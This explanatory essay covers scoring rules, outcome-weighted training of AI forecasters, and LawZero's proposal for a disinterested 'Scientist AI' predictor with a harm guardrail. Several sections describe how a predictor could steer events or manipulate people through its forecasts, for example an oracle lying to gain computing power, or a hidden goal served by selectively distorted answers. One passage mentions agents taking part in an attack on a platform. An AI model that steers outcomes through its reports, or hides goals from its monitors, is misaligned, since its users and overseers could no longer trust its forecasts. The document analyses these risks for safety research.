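# Outcome-neutral accuracy objectives and value-weighted evaluation of AI advisors

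## Accuracy, stakes and four ways to weight a score

AI systems that forecast or advise give people probabilities to act on, such as a 10% chance that the river will flood a town tomorrow. Developers train these systems, and evaluators grade them, by comparing the probabilities with what then happens. They can use an outcome-neutral objective, which considers accuracy alone. It rewards a match with the evidence and gives no credit for one outcome occurring over another. Or they can bring values into the comparison, because a missed flood may kill people while a false alarm wastes sandbags. "Weighting by value" can mean at least four different operations, which differ in how they affect the honesty of the forecast and the incentives of the forecaster.

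Three people in the town read the forecast. A shopkeeper can put up a flood barrier for £500 and save £20,000 of stock. A farmer can move a herd to higher ground for £1,000 and save £10,000. A factory manager can halt production and lift the machines clear for £40,000, preventing £100,000 of damage. The cost ratio, c = C/L, is the cost of acting, C, divided by the loss that acting prevents, L. It is 0.025 for the shopkeeper, 0.10 for the farmer and 0.40 for the factory manager. Acting costs C whether or not there is a flood. Not acting costs pL on average, where p is the probability of a flood. So anyone who wants the lowest expected cost should act when p exceeds c. With p at 0.10, the shopkeeper should put up the barrier, the factory should keep running, and the farmer's expected cost is the same either way.

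Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state the same rule as a theorem about classifiers, programs that sort cases into two groups, in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. If the program's probabilities agree with observed frequencies, the best threshold for acting equals the cost ratio. They work with regret, which is the cost of the decisions a forecast leads to minus the cost under perfect knowledge. A farmer who knew the future would pay £1,000 to move the herd on flood days and nothing on dry ones. Moving the herd needlessly therefore has a regret of £1,000, and leaving it to drown has a regret of £9,000 (the £10,000 loss minus the £1,000 cost of moving it). For this farmer, a missed flood is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

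Flood managers do not always do this calculation. In the British technical report *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in FIM* (flood incident management), the basic method is for managers to choose a threshold, such as 20%, 40% or 60%, using judgement and local knowledge, while the more elaborate methods start from costs and benefits. A 10% forecast is below all three thresholds, though the shopkeeper has good reason to act on it. Verkade (2011) found that the best time to issue a flood warning also depends on the forecast's uncertainty and the recipient's cost ratio.

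### Grading the forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability after the event. Write q for the reported probability of a flood, and let y be 1 if the flood comes and 0 if it does not. Two rules dominate practice. Both appear here as losses, so that lower is better:

Brier loss = (q − y)²

Log loss = −log q if y = 1, and −log(1 − q) if y = 0

A report of 10% has a Brier loss of 0.81 if the town floods and 0.01 if it stays dry; the log losses (with natural logarithms) are 2.30 and 0.11. The two rules treat extreme reports differently. If the town floods, lowering the report from 1% to 0.1% raises the Brier loss only slightly, from 0.980 to 0.998, but raises the log loss from 4.6 to 6.9. Log loss has no upper limit.

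What the two rules share is propriety. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. For Brier loss the proof takes two lines. If the flood has probability p, the expected loss from reporting q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, so the expected loss is lowest when q = p, which makes the squared term zero. In the example, an honest forecast of 10% has an expected loss of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a flat "no flood" and 0.25 for an overcautious forecast of 50%.

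A grade can easily be improper by accident. Suppose the grade is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, with higher being better. With p = 0.10, the expected grade for reporting q is 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q, so the best report is zero. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss this linear score as intuitively appealing but improper. They also discuss the most familiar grade, the share of cases in which the outcome the forecaster rated likelier occurred. It is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who thinks the probability is 10% gets the same expected grade for saying 10%, 0.1% or 49%.

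Propriety concerns incentives, while calibration is one part of forecast quality. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a forecaster as calibrated if events given probability p occur with relative frequency p. This is a weak requirement by itself. Suppose that in a wet season half the days carry a 2% chance of flooding and the other half 18%. A forecaster who says 10% every day is calibrated, and so is one who says 2% or 18% according to the kind of day. The second has a lower average Brier loss (0.084 against 0.090) and is more useful to the shopkeeper, who can leave the barrier in the shed on the 2% days.

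### Four meanings of "weighting by value"

Two things matter about any weighting scheme: whether the honest report remains the best report, and whether the predictor gains a stake in what happens. The predictor has a stake if its score depends on which outcome occurs, apart from how well it predicted.

A **question weight** is the importance given to a question before its outcome is known. An evaluator who grades flood forecasts for ten towns might count the town with the hospital five times. Multiplying a loss by five does not move its minimum, and a sum of proper scores is proper, so honest forecasts remain optimal for every town. The weight also doesn't favour either outcome, since it is the same whether or not the town floods. It may change where a learner with limited capacity becomes accurate, which is presumably why the evaluator wanted it. The evaluator has to fix the weight in advance,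 because raising it after learning that the town has flooded is a different operation with different results.

A **threshold weight** is the importance given to errors near the probabilities or values at which decisions change. If the forecast serves only the three people above, an evaluator could add up their regrets and ignore all other cost ratios. The honest probability is the best guide at each cost ratio, so it is also the best guide for any mixture of them, though another report may do equally well. Here a report of 30% ties with 10%, because it would lead the shopkeeper and the factory manager to the same decisions and would not increase the farmer's expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery give the exact condition, which goes back to the statistician Mark Schervish: the score is strictly proper only if every interval of cost ratios, however short, carries some weight.

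The same device works for quantities such as the height of the river. The continuous ranked probability score grades a whole distribution by adding up the Brier losses for every question of the form "will the water stay below z?". Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, put a weight on z, so that an evaluator can emphasise heights near the top of the flood defences while keeping the score proper. The weight depends on the height in the question, not on the height the water actually reached.

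With an **outcome weight**, by contrast, the importance of a case depends on what happened. Errors on flood days might count double, or nine times, while errors on dry days count once. Machine-learning engineers routinely do this and call it class weighting, either because the event is rare in their data or because missing it does serious harm. The predictor then no longer gets the best expected score by reporting its honest probability. It also acquires a lopsided stake in the outcome, since the same error brings a larger penalty when the flood comes, although a flood it predicted with certainty would still bring none.

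An **outcome reward** is given for a good result in the world, whatever the forecast was. For example, a fixed penalty could be added to the Brier loss each time the town floods. Adding a term that depends only on the outcome leaves a proper score proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note, because the term does not depend on the report q. But that holds only while the forecaster has no influence on whether the town floods. Suppose a report of 40% would lead the town to close a floodgate, cutting the chance of a flood from 10% to 5%. On Brier loss alone, the honest report of 10% does better, with an expected loss of 0.09 against 0.17 for the exaggerated one. With a penalty of 5 for each flood, the totals become 0.59 and 0.42, so exaggerating does better. That result may be desirable in this case, but the report is no longer a forecast, and the factory manager who reads 40% cannot tell that the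 chance is 5%.

| | What it changes | Is the honest report still best? | Does the predictor gain a stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question weight | The importance of a question, before its outcome | Yes | No |
| Threshold weight | The importance of errors near certain probabilities or values | Yes, though other reports may tie | No |
| Outcome weight | The importance of a case, according to what happened | No | A lopsided one |
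| Outcome reward | Payment for a result, whatever the forecast | Yes, if the forecast cannot affect the result | Yes |

The two "No" entries in the last column also assume that the forecast does not affect events. A predictor that can influence events could lower even a plain Brier loss by making those events easier to predict.

### What an outcome weight does to a forecast

The distortion has an exact form. With weight w on floods, the expected log loss from reporting q is

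−wp log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and therefore

q = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

With w = 1 this is q = p, so ordinary log loss is strictly proper. Any other weight multiplies the odds by w. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Doubling the weight makes the odds 2 to 9, and the best report becomes 0.18. With w = 9 the odds are even and the best report is 0.50, because in a hundred such days, ten with floods and ninety without, counting each flood nine times gives ninety against ninety.

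Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, proved that the same formula holds for every differentiable, strictly proper loss on a yes-or-no event, not just logarithmic loss. They write the weights as shares that add up to one, so 0.9 on the event and 0.1 on its absence corresponds to w = 9. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in a set of 112,120 chest X-rays, with weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 on the positive cases. Only the evenly weighted networks gave calibrated probabilities. The others overstated the chance of pneumonia by about the amount the formula predicts. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, also use a 99-to-1 weight as their main medical example, which turns an honest 10% into 92%.

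Anyone who knows w can undo the damage by solving the formula for p:

p = q/(q + w(1 − q)).

The correction converts a report of 0.50 at w = 9 back to 0.10. When Caplin and colleagues applied it to their X-ray scores, the scores became calibrated again.

For a single decision there may be no need to undo anything. The weighted report passes 0.5 exactly when wp exceeds 1 − p, that is, when p exceeds 1/(1 + w). At w = 9 that is 0.1. Cutting the weighted report at 0.5 and cutting the honest probability at 0.1 thus give the same decision in every case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the corresponding theorem for training data: changing the proportion of positive and negative examples is equivalent to moving the threshold. And 9 is the right weight for the farmer, whose missed floods are nine times as costly as false alarms. If the farmer were the only reader,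 an outcome weight would be a roundabout but harmless way of setting the threshold, at least for a predictor that reaches the best possible report. (Real learners fall short of it, and for them the weight can also change what they learn.)

The weighted report misleads other readers. The factory manager's cost ratio is 0.40, so a reported probability of 50% appears to justify spending £40,000. The advisor's actual estimate of 10% would have shown that the expected saving is only £10,000. Without knowing w, the manager can't correct the figure or tell whether a reported 50% began as 10% or 50%. If the developers gave floods and fires different weights, each forecast needs its own correction.

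An outcome weight also gives the predictor an incentive its designers are unlikely to have intended. Under ordinary log loss, the best expected loss is 0.33 whether a flood has a 10% or a 90% chance. With a weight of w = 9 on floods, it is 1.25 at 10% and 0.54 at 90%. A predictor able to influence the river would therefore score better by making a flood likely than by making it unlikely.

Gneiting and Ranjan showed that, for forecasts of any quantity, multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the realised outcome makes the score improper. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show that if the true density is g(y) and the weight is w(y), a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a density proportional to w(y)g(y). The flood formula is the case with two outcomes. Grading forecasters only after disasters is the limiting case, in which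 ordinary days have weight zero and forecasters score best by predicting disaster every time.

The term "outcome-weighted" can mislead, because statisticians also use it for some scores that are proper. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, describes a family in which the evaluator reweights the forecast by w and then multiplies the score by w. This leaves the forecaster no reason to distort the forecast, because the evaluator has in effect already done so. However, if the weight is one for floods and zero otherwise, such a score evaluates the predicted water level given a flood but ignores the predicted probability of a flood. Below, "outcome weight" always means multiplying the score by w without reweighting the forecast.

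### The question and four answers

Should developers train and grade an AI forecaster or adviser on accuracy alone, or should some errors and outcomes count for more? If some should count for more, which of these four weights should developers use, and at what stage?

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training predictors to have no stake in the world, by ensuring that no training signal depends on the effects of deploying their own predictions. Flores and colleagues represent evaluators who judge forecasts by the decisions they support and would weight the thresholds that users actually face. Elkan, like Autor and colleagues, would have the machine learn plain probabilities and bring in the stakes afterwards, when someone has to decide. Some philosophers of science doubt that anyone can keep values out of a forecast, because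 people must choose what to predict and how much evidence is enough before they can report a probability.

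## The case for training predictors without a stake in outcomes

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build an AI that models the world accurately and has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues argue that both stages of training today's language models produce implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that the model's answers may not reveal. In the first stage, developers train a model to continue human text. People write to persuade, flatter and protect themselves, so a model that imitates their writing may acquire the same tendencies. In the second stage, developers reward the model for answers that people like, which ties the training signal to an answer's effect on its reader.

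Their alternative depends on a distinction between predicting and steering. A political forecaster may put the chance of a coup at 60% because the evidence supports it, or because the number will frighten the government into resigning. The forecaster needs to understand plots and plotters in either case, but is steering only in the second. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares the ideal predictor to the laws of physics. A good simulation of them would give the same result whoever stood to gain from it.

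Rewarding a predictor only for accuracy doesn't make it neutral about outcomes. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who has to predict the team's results. The player can forecast defeat and then throw the game, and a proper scoring rule would fully reward the accurate forecast. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). They want to pursue intelligence while limiting the other two.

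### From raw text to a guarded answer

LawZero's proposed system, Scientist AI, starts with a change to the training data. Suppose a newspaper writes that the town's new flood barrier will hold. An ordinary language model trains on that sentence unchanged. LawZero would instead record that this newspaper made this claim on this date, which is true whether or not the barrier holds. It calls this conversion contextualisation. It would reserve a separate, factual form for direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements, so a reading from the river gauge could go in as a fact. Training on a million posts by flat-Earthers would then teach the predictor about the people who wrote them, without necessarily making it more confident that the Earth is flat.

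The claim still matters because its truth may explain why the record exists. The newspaper may have praised the barrier because engineers had tested it, or because the council was buying advertisements. The training procedure must include the truth of each recorded claim among the candidate explanations, and the predictor must give it a probability. Users can later ask about the barrier in the factual form and, if all goes well, get an answer about the barrier rather than about what a journalist would write. In politics and psychology nearly all the records are claims, so what the predictor learns about the factual form has to carry over from subjects such as mathematics, where verified facts are plentiful. Bengio and colleagues treat this transfer as an assumption that experiments need to check. When asked at the 2025 talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the risk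 that these unobserved variables would drift in meaning.

The next step is to train the predictor. Its target is a Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

which is the probability of statement y in context x, after conditioning a prior P_0 on a fixed dataset D_n of n records. The prior covers a very wide range of causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. Conditioning shifts weight towards the models that explain the records well. If one model of the river gives tomorrow's flood a 30% chance, another gives it 5%, and the data leave them with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the posterior is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. No computer can carry out this sum over all possible models, so a neural network Q approximates it. The training objective J is zero if Q matches P_n on every query and positive otherwise. This is much like strict propriety, with the posterior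 in place of the forecaster's true belief. By an "honest" answer Bengio and colleagues mean one that follows the posterior regardless of what the answer will bring about. An honest answer can still be wrong, if the data are thin or the prior is poor.

Finally, a separate layer of code, the scaffold, decides what to release. It asks Q for an answer, then asks how likely some designated harm H would be if the system released that answer, and how likely if it released nothing. With logit p = log[p/(1 − p)], the added risk is

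logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | no release),

or zero if that is negative. If the added risk reaches a threshold α, the user gets no prediction. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Q puts the chance at 55%, and puts the chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm at 30%, so the scaffold withholds it. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the added risk would be 3.7. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand counts for more, at 4.6. The rule responds to proportional increases in risk, and developers who care about absolute risk must allow for that when they choose α.

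People therefore account for the stakes at deployment, by defining the harm and setting the threshold. But training also involves some choices about stakes. Bengio and colleagues require the objective to give a minimum share of its weight to queries about harm, so that the predictor becomes accurate on the queries the guardrail relies on. This weight depends only on the question, so the posterior remains the best answer to every query.

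### What consequence invariance requires

Consequence invariance requires that training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what follows from deploying its answers. This applies to the objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the network. It covers consequences that have occurred, that the system predicts or that somebody wants.

It plainly forbids rewards for real-world effects, even good ones such as fewer flood deaths. It also forbids developers to choose the saved version whose forecasts had the lowest error after deployment, because a version's forecasts can lower its error by making events easier to predict. It rules out training for expected future accuracy for the same reason. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that earlier thinking about oracles (AI systems that only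 answer questions) had gone wrong on this point. An oracle rewarded for accuracy over its whole future could gain by lying now to obtain more computing power, or by making the world simpler. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, likewise warn that an oracle's answers can manipulate the world.

The rule allows a predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalise these forecasts for departing from the posterior, but not because the outcome is unwelcome. Developers may also record what happened after deployment and add it to a larger dataset for a later training run. The scaffold may weigh consequences openly, using criteria that people can audit, for instance when several forecasts would each come true if published.

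Under this rule, a flood agency could train next year's predictor on this year's floods, but it could not keep whichever of two predictors performed better this year. This is demanding for a business, since companies normally keep the version of a product that did best with customers.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Their definition considers every relabelling σ of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a future toss of a fair coin. An objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every predictor Q and every such σ. They prove that these relabellings leave the posterior itself unchanged, and argue that an objective that rewarded predictors for bringing about heads would not be consequence-invariant.

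Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a point that moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. The published probability of a step to the right becomes the real probability, as long as it lies between a quarter and three quarters, so a predictor could steer the point by what it publishes. If the predictor obeys the symmetry and pushes the point right at position 3, it must push it equally hard to the left at −3. It therefore cannot steer the point to +5 from both sides. It could still steer the point to zero, because pushing towards zero from both sides is symmetrical. The protection the definition gives depends on how many such symmetries the real world has and whether the predictor's queries can express them. Bengio and colleagues leave that question open, along with the exact relation between the mathematical definition and the plain rule.

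### The bound on dangerous predictors

Perfect training would end at the posterior, but real training stops short of it, and some imperfect predictors might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, compared with never answering, by more than a limit A_safe. Their theorem of July 2026 bounds the probability that training has produced such a predictor, at any step:

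Pr(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The predictors that random initialisation could produce can be grouped into narrow bands by their loss J. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, and C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. The product of the two bounds the fraction of dangerous predictors after training. If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies the fraction by at most a thousand, the bound is one in a billion. If the figures are 1% and 100, the bound is 1, which gives no assurance.

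The proof takes one line. Summing over the bands B,

Pr(dangerous) = Σ Pr(dangerous | B) Pr(B) ≤ C_bad R_shell Σ Pr(B) = C_bad R_shell.

The case then depends on the two factors, which nobody can compute directly. The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists. The claim that both factors are small has been argued for but not proved.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes coordination. Bengio's 2025 talk compared causing such harm by chance to winning at Go with random moves. If one move in a hundred is good and a win takes a hundred good moves, the chance of winning is 10^−200. The 2026 paper gives the example of a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of dangerous predictors would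 be 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues offer that number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is small only because the illustration treats errors as independent, and a network's errors often have a common cause. Suppose a predictor had learned to treat growing dependence on the chatbot as a sign of recovery. That one misunderstanding could produce all ten thousand errors. The fraction of predictors that are dangerous would then be the fraction that had the misunderstanding, which might be one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic error would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would conflict with much else the predictor has learned and so raise the loss.

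An appendix puts the reasoning into a sharper form. Within a band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most

exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ),

where d is roughly the number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can differ, Ψ measures how quickly harmful patterns thin out as d grows, N counts the patterns of error that would cause the harm, and K and K₀ allow for accidental bias from training and initialisation. Since d is astronomically large and the other terms should depend mainly on the particular harm, Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to dominate. They also identify how this could fail. Ψ may shrink if the harmful errors lie in directions along which predictors vary freely with little effect on the loss. A shared misunderstanding that the training data seldom expose would be such a case.

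Bengio's informal account of the result is more reassuring than the theorem. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck. Ordinary random networks are harmless, but they are also useless and sit in the high-loss bands. R_shell is a worst case over every band, including those where a network predicts very well. A random network almost never lands in those low-loss bands, but one that did would be highly capable, and the harmlessness of ordinary random networks is weak evidence that it would be safe.

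The case for a small C_bad depends on consequence invariance. With no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, training can concentrate on them only by accident, for example if danger correlates with the size of the gradients that steer the optimiser. This is plausible, and researchers could look for such correlations and search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, although finding none would not prove it.

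Readers who doubt C_bad can use a simpler result. If Q converges to the posterior, and a guardrail running on the posterior would be safe, the system becomes safe in the limit. The second condition is also an assumption, because many releases that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one.

Bengio and colleagues state the limits of their work. Their bound covers harmful goals or patterns within the predictor. It does not cover uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or computing power, people who put accurate answers to bad use, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. It also measures danger by the posterior, so it can miss a hazard that has left no trace in the data, and it assumes that nobody has manipulated the dataset. Contextualisation has a set of requirements but no completed algorithm. The guardrail assumes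 that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is often untrue for a flood-warning service, and Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis.

### Does double weight amount to a preference?

Fornasiere and colleagues apply the idea of disinterest to ordinary classifiers. They call a system goal-directed if it breaks a prior symmetry, favouring one outcome over another with all else equal. They write that a classifier trained on plain log likelihood is not goal-directed, but one trained with double the weight on one class "does have a preference".

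Suppose a loss function gives errors double weight when a fair coin lands heads. The best report for the probability of heads is then 67% instead of the honest 50%. Moving the double weight to tails would change the best report to 33%, although the coin is the same. Fornasiere and colleagues are therefore right in the sense that the weighted loss fails the mathematical definition of consequence invariance, and its best report is no longer the posterior.

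Yet the same loss can satisfy the plain rule if developers apply the double weight to a fixed set of past coin tosses, because the training signal then does not depend on anything that happens after deployment. The weight changes what the predictor reports but does not reward it for producing heads.

An outcome weight gives the predictor a lopsided stake, which would matter if developers trained it on the results of its own deployment, since training could then favour a predictor that made floods likely. Such feedback is dangerous even without the weight. Training only on past data avoids the feedback, but it does not make a weighted report honest.

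A fixed tilt also behaves very differently from a goal. In the example of the moving point, a predictor that always leaned to the right by the same amount would fail the symmetry test, and the point would drift right and never settle. A predictor with the goal of reaching +5 would have to push the point right when it was below +5 and left when it was above, and keep correcting whenever chance knocked it away. A fixed tilt lacks this ability to reach a result despite disturbances, which Bengio called agency in his 2025 talk.

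In the guardrail example, suppose developers had put double weight on the harm H. An estimate of 1% would become 2%, and an estimate of 30% would become 46%. But the scaffold compares log-odds, and doubling the odds adds the same amount to both. The added risk stays at 3.7, so for a given answer the scaffold makes the same decision as before. (A rule that limited the probability itself would be affected.) A predictor that served a goal, such as getting the town to build a dam, would have to distort its estimates in a much more elaborate way, which no single correction could undo. It might overstate the flood risk before the council's vote, understate the cost of the dam, and answer other questions accurately so that people kept trusting it.

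So giving one class double weight breaches neutrality and can mislead readers like the factory manager, but it is weak evidence of agency. Anyone can correct for a single published weight. If developers gave thousands of topics separate, undisclosed weights, however, the many small biases could add up to something close to a goal.

### Competitiveness, timing and inner goals

Critics who accept the distinction between predicting and steering may still doubt Scientist AI on practical grounds. As Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, summarises their case, the approach may prove less solid in practice than in theory, and the leading companies are advancing so fast, at such expense, that it could arrive too late to matter. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

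Bengio replies that only the training objective and the form of the data need to change, so LawZero can reuse the architectures and methods that other developers have already developed. It plans to train small models from scratch, with fewer than ten billion parameters, and to fine-tune larger existing ones, measuring whether honesty improves and capability is maintained. The first use would be as a guardrail on other companies' agents. Bengio accepts that the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch, so it would not cover a fine-tuned model, which is the version most likely to be ready in time.

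The predictor could still be useful as a monitor, because a monitor built differently from the agent it watches is less likely to share the agent's faults. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, discuss an incident in which roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They present Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside restricted permissions, independent checks and monitoring. Before an agent installed a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the chance that the patch would interrupt an essential service. This role is more modest than solving misalignment completely, and it doesn't depend on the bound being tight.

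An older worry is that a system that only predicts will fall behind one that can run experiments and practise using tools. Bengio answers that a good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reveal, leaving people or the scaffold to carry it out, and can learn from records of what other agents did. Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than present models, because explicit causal reasoning should hold up better when conditions change. Wiblin objected that, if so, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio replied that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to current methods. Neither argument substitutes for a comparison of models trained on the same data.

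Customers want agents, and a predictor can easily be turned into one by asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking that action. Bengio plans to build an agent this way, using the same network to choose actions and judge harm, and training it so that its choice of actions does not exploit errors in its judgement of harm. He expects similar mathematics to apply, but the July 2026 bound does not cover such agents. The online post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the project will meet the same alignment failures as agentic AI. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 design does not require this, since its predictor must model the effects of its own released answers.

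Goals might also arise inside the network without being rewarded. One objection to the essay *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* was that developers fit predictors to past observations, rather than confining an existing agent and asking it for forecasts. The response was that the model that best fits the observations may itself be a consequentialist, meaning a system that selects its behaviour by the results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

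Bengio and colleagues reply that a network with a hidden goal would have to depart from the posterior on many safety queries in a coordinated way, and that the objective penalises each departure. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes long plans harder, and any step-by-step reasoning must use explicit statements whose probabilities are consistent with each other. These are real obstacles, but the penalty may be slight. If ten thousand answers out of a trillion served a hidden goal, the average loss would barely move unless training gave those queries extra weight. The required minimum share for harm queries helps, but it can't ensure that training samples the particular queries that matter. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network could hold beliefs that it never expresses in language. Their reply therefore depends on the claim that dangerous predictors are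 rare among predictors of equal loss, and they list bounding R_shell for specific threats as an open problem.

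## The case for judging forecasts by the decisions they support

While LawZero's researchers worry about what training might lead a predictor to do, meteorologists and medical statisticians have mostly asked whether people decide better with a forecast than without one. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three kinds of goodness. A forecast has consistency if it matches what the forecaster believes, quality if it matches what then happens, and value if it benefits the people who use it. Proper scoring rules encourage consistency and measure quality, but value also depends on the users. Murphy held that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value", which Palmer and Richardson (2014) quoted at the start of their essay *Decisions, decisions…!*.

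In the small town by the river, a large improvement in forecast quality can have less value than a small one. Suppose new gauges allow the flood agency to correctly forecast 90% on certain days when it used to forecast 50%. The expected Brier loss on those days falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but the shopkeeper, the farmer and the factory manager would all have acted at 50% anyway, so none of them gains. Now suppose the agency corrects a forecast of 3% to the true 2%. The expected Brier loss falls by only 0.0001, but the shopkeeper, whose cost ratio is 0.025, no longer spends £500 putting up the barrier to avoid an expected loss of £400.

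### The decisions behind an accuracy score

Quality and value are nevertheless closely related, and a short calculation shows how. In units of the loss L, a needless precaution has a regret of c and a missed flood a regret of 1 − c. If each user acts when the forecast q is at least c, averaging evenly over all cost ratios from 0 to 1 gives

flood: ∫ (1 − c) dc from q to 1 = (1 − q)²/2

no flood: ∫ c dc from 0 to q = q²/2.

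Each of these is half the corresponding Brier loss, so the Brier score is twice the average regret of a population whose cost ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of two when they state the theorem, although the proof in their appendix ends with it. The omission doesn't change how models rank, because it scales every model's score by the same factor.

Log loss comes from the same calculation with different weights. If each cost ratio has weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the integrals become

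flood: ∫ (1/c) dc from q to 1 = −log q

no flood: ∫ 1/(1 − c) dc from 0 to q = −log(1 − q),

which is log loss exactly. The weight is 4 at a cost ratio of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01. Put another way, log loss spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of c, so that cost ratios with odds between 1:1000 and 1:100 count as much as those between 1:10 and 1:1. This explains why lowering a report from 1% to 0.1% before a flood costs so much more under log loss than under the Brier score. (The weights have an infinite sum, so log loss is a weighted total of regret rather than an average.)

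Flores and colleagues trace the integral to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, and credit Schervish (1989) with interpreting it as a collection of decisions. Schervish proved that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of regrets at different cost ratios, so proper scores differ only in how they weight those ratios. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof under somewhat restrictive assumptions.

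An evaluator who picks an accuracy score has therefore also picked a distribution of stakes, perhaps without noticing. The Brier score puts half its weight on cost ratios above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Hardly any patient would consider a false alarm worse than a missed curable cancer. The share of correct classifications, which most machine-learning papers call accuracy, puts all its weight on a cost ratio of 0.5. Flores and colleagues point out that in prostate cancer screening, this would treat erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

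The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the most common score in medicine, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, AUC reflects average regret over cost ratios drawn from the model's own risk estimates. Comparing two models by AUC can therefore weight the cost ratios differently for each model, even on the same patients, and both weightings may be unrelated to what the patients want.

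Despite the theorem, a scientist can use a Brier score without endorsing its stakes, and may simply want probabilities close to the true ones. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) recommends the score as a measure of that closeness. An error of ε in every probability raises the expected score by ε². If one forecast has no more regret than another at any cost ratio, every proper score rates it at least as good. The weights matter when each forecast is better for some users, because any single number must then trade those users off against each other.

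Levinstein (2017) gives a philosophical version of the argument. Philosophers in the field of epistemic utility theory judge degrees of belief by their accuracy, and require a strictly proper measure of it. Levinstein starts from practical decisions instead. Inaccurate beliefs make people more likely to choose wrongly, given what they want, and the resulting losses can be averaged over the decisions they might face. Schervish's theorem shows that, under some natural assumptions, this average is a proper scoring rule. Both approaches therefore lead to the same family of measures, but not necessarily to the same measure within it, because someone who expects to decide mostly about minor precautions against grave losses has reason to care most about errors at low probabilities.

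### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors often know roughly which decisions a model will inform, so they needn't average over all of them. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. This threshold t plays the same role as the cost ratio, and so reveals how the patient weighs the two kinds of error. The net benefit of a model is

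TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients, TP (true positives) counts those with the disease whom the model would have doctors treat, and FP (false positives) counts those it would have them treat needlessly. At t = 10%, each needless treatment subtracts one ninth of a true positive.

A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against t, with curves for treating everyone and for treating no one (always zero) as defaults. Using a model that falls below either default at a given threshold does harm, because doctors would do better to ignore it. At any fixed threshold, net benefit ranks models exactly as regret does. Flores and colleagues convert regret to net benefit with the formula π − R/(1 − c), where π is the share of patients with the disease and R is the regret at c = t.

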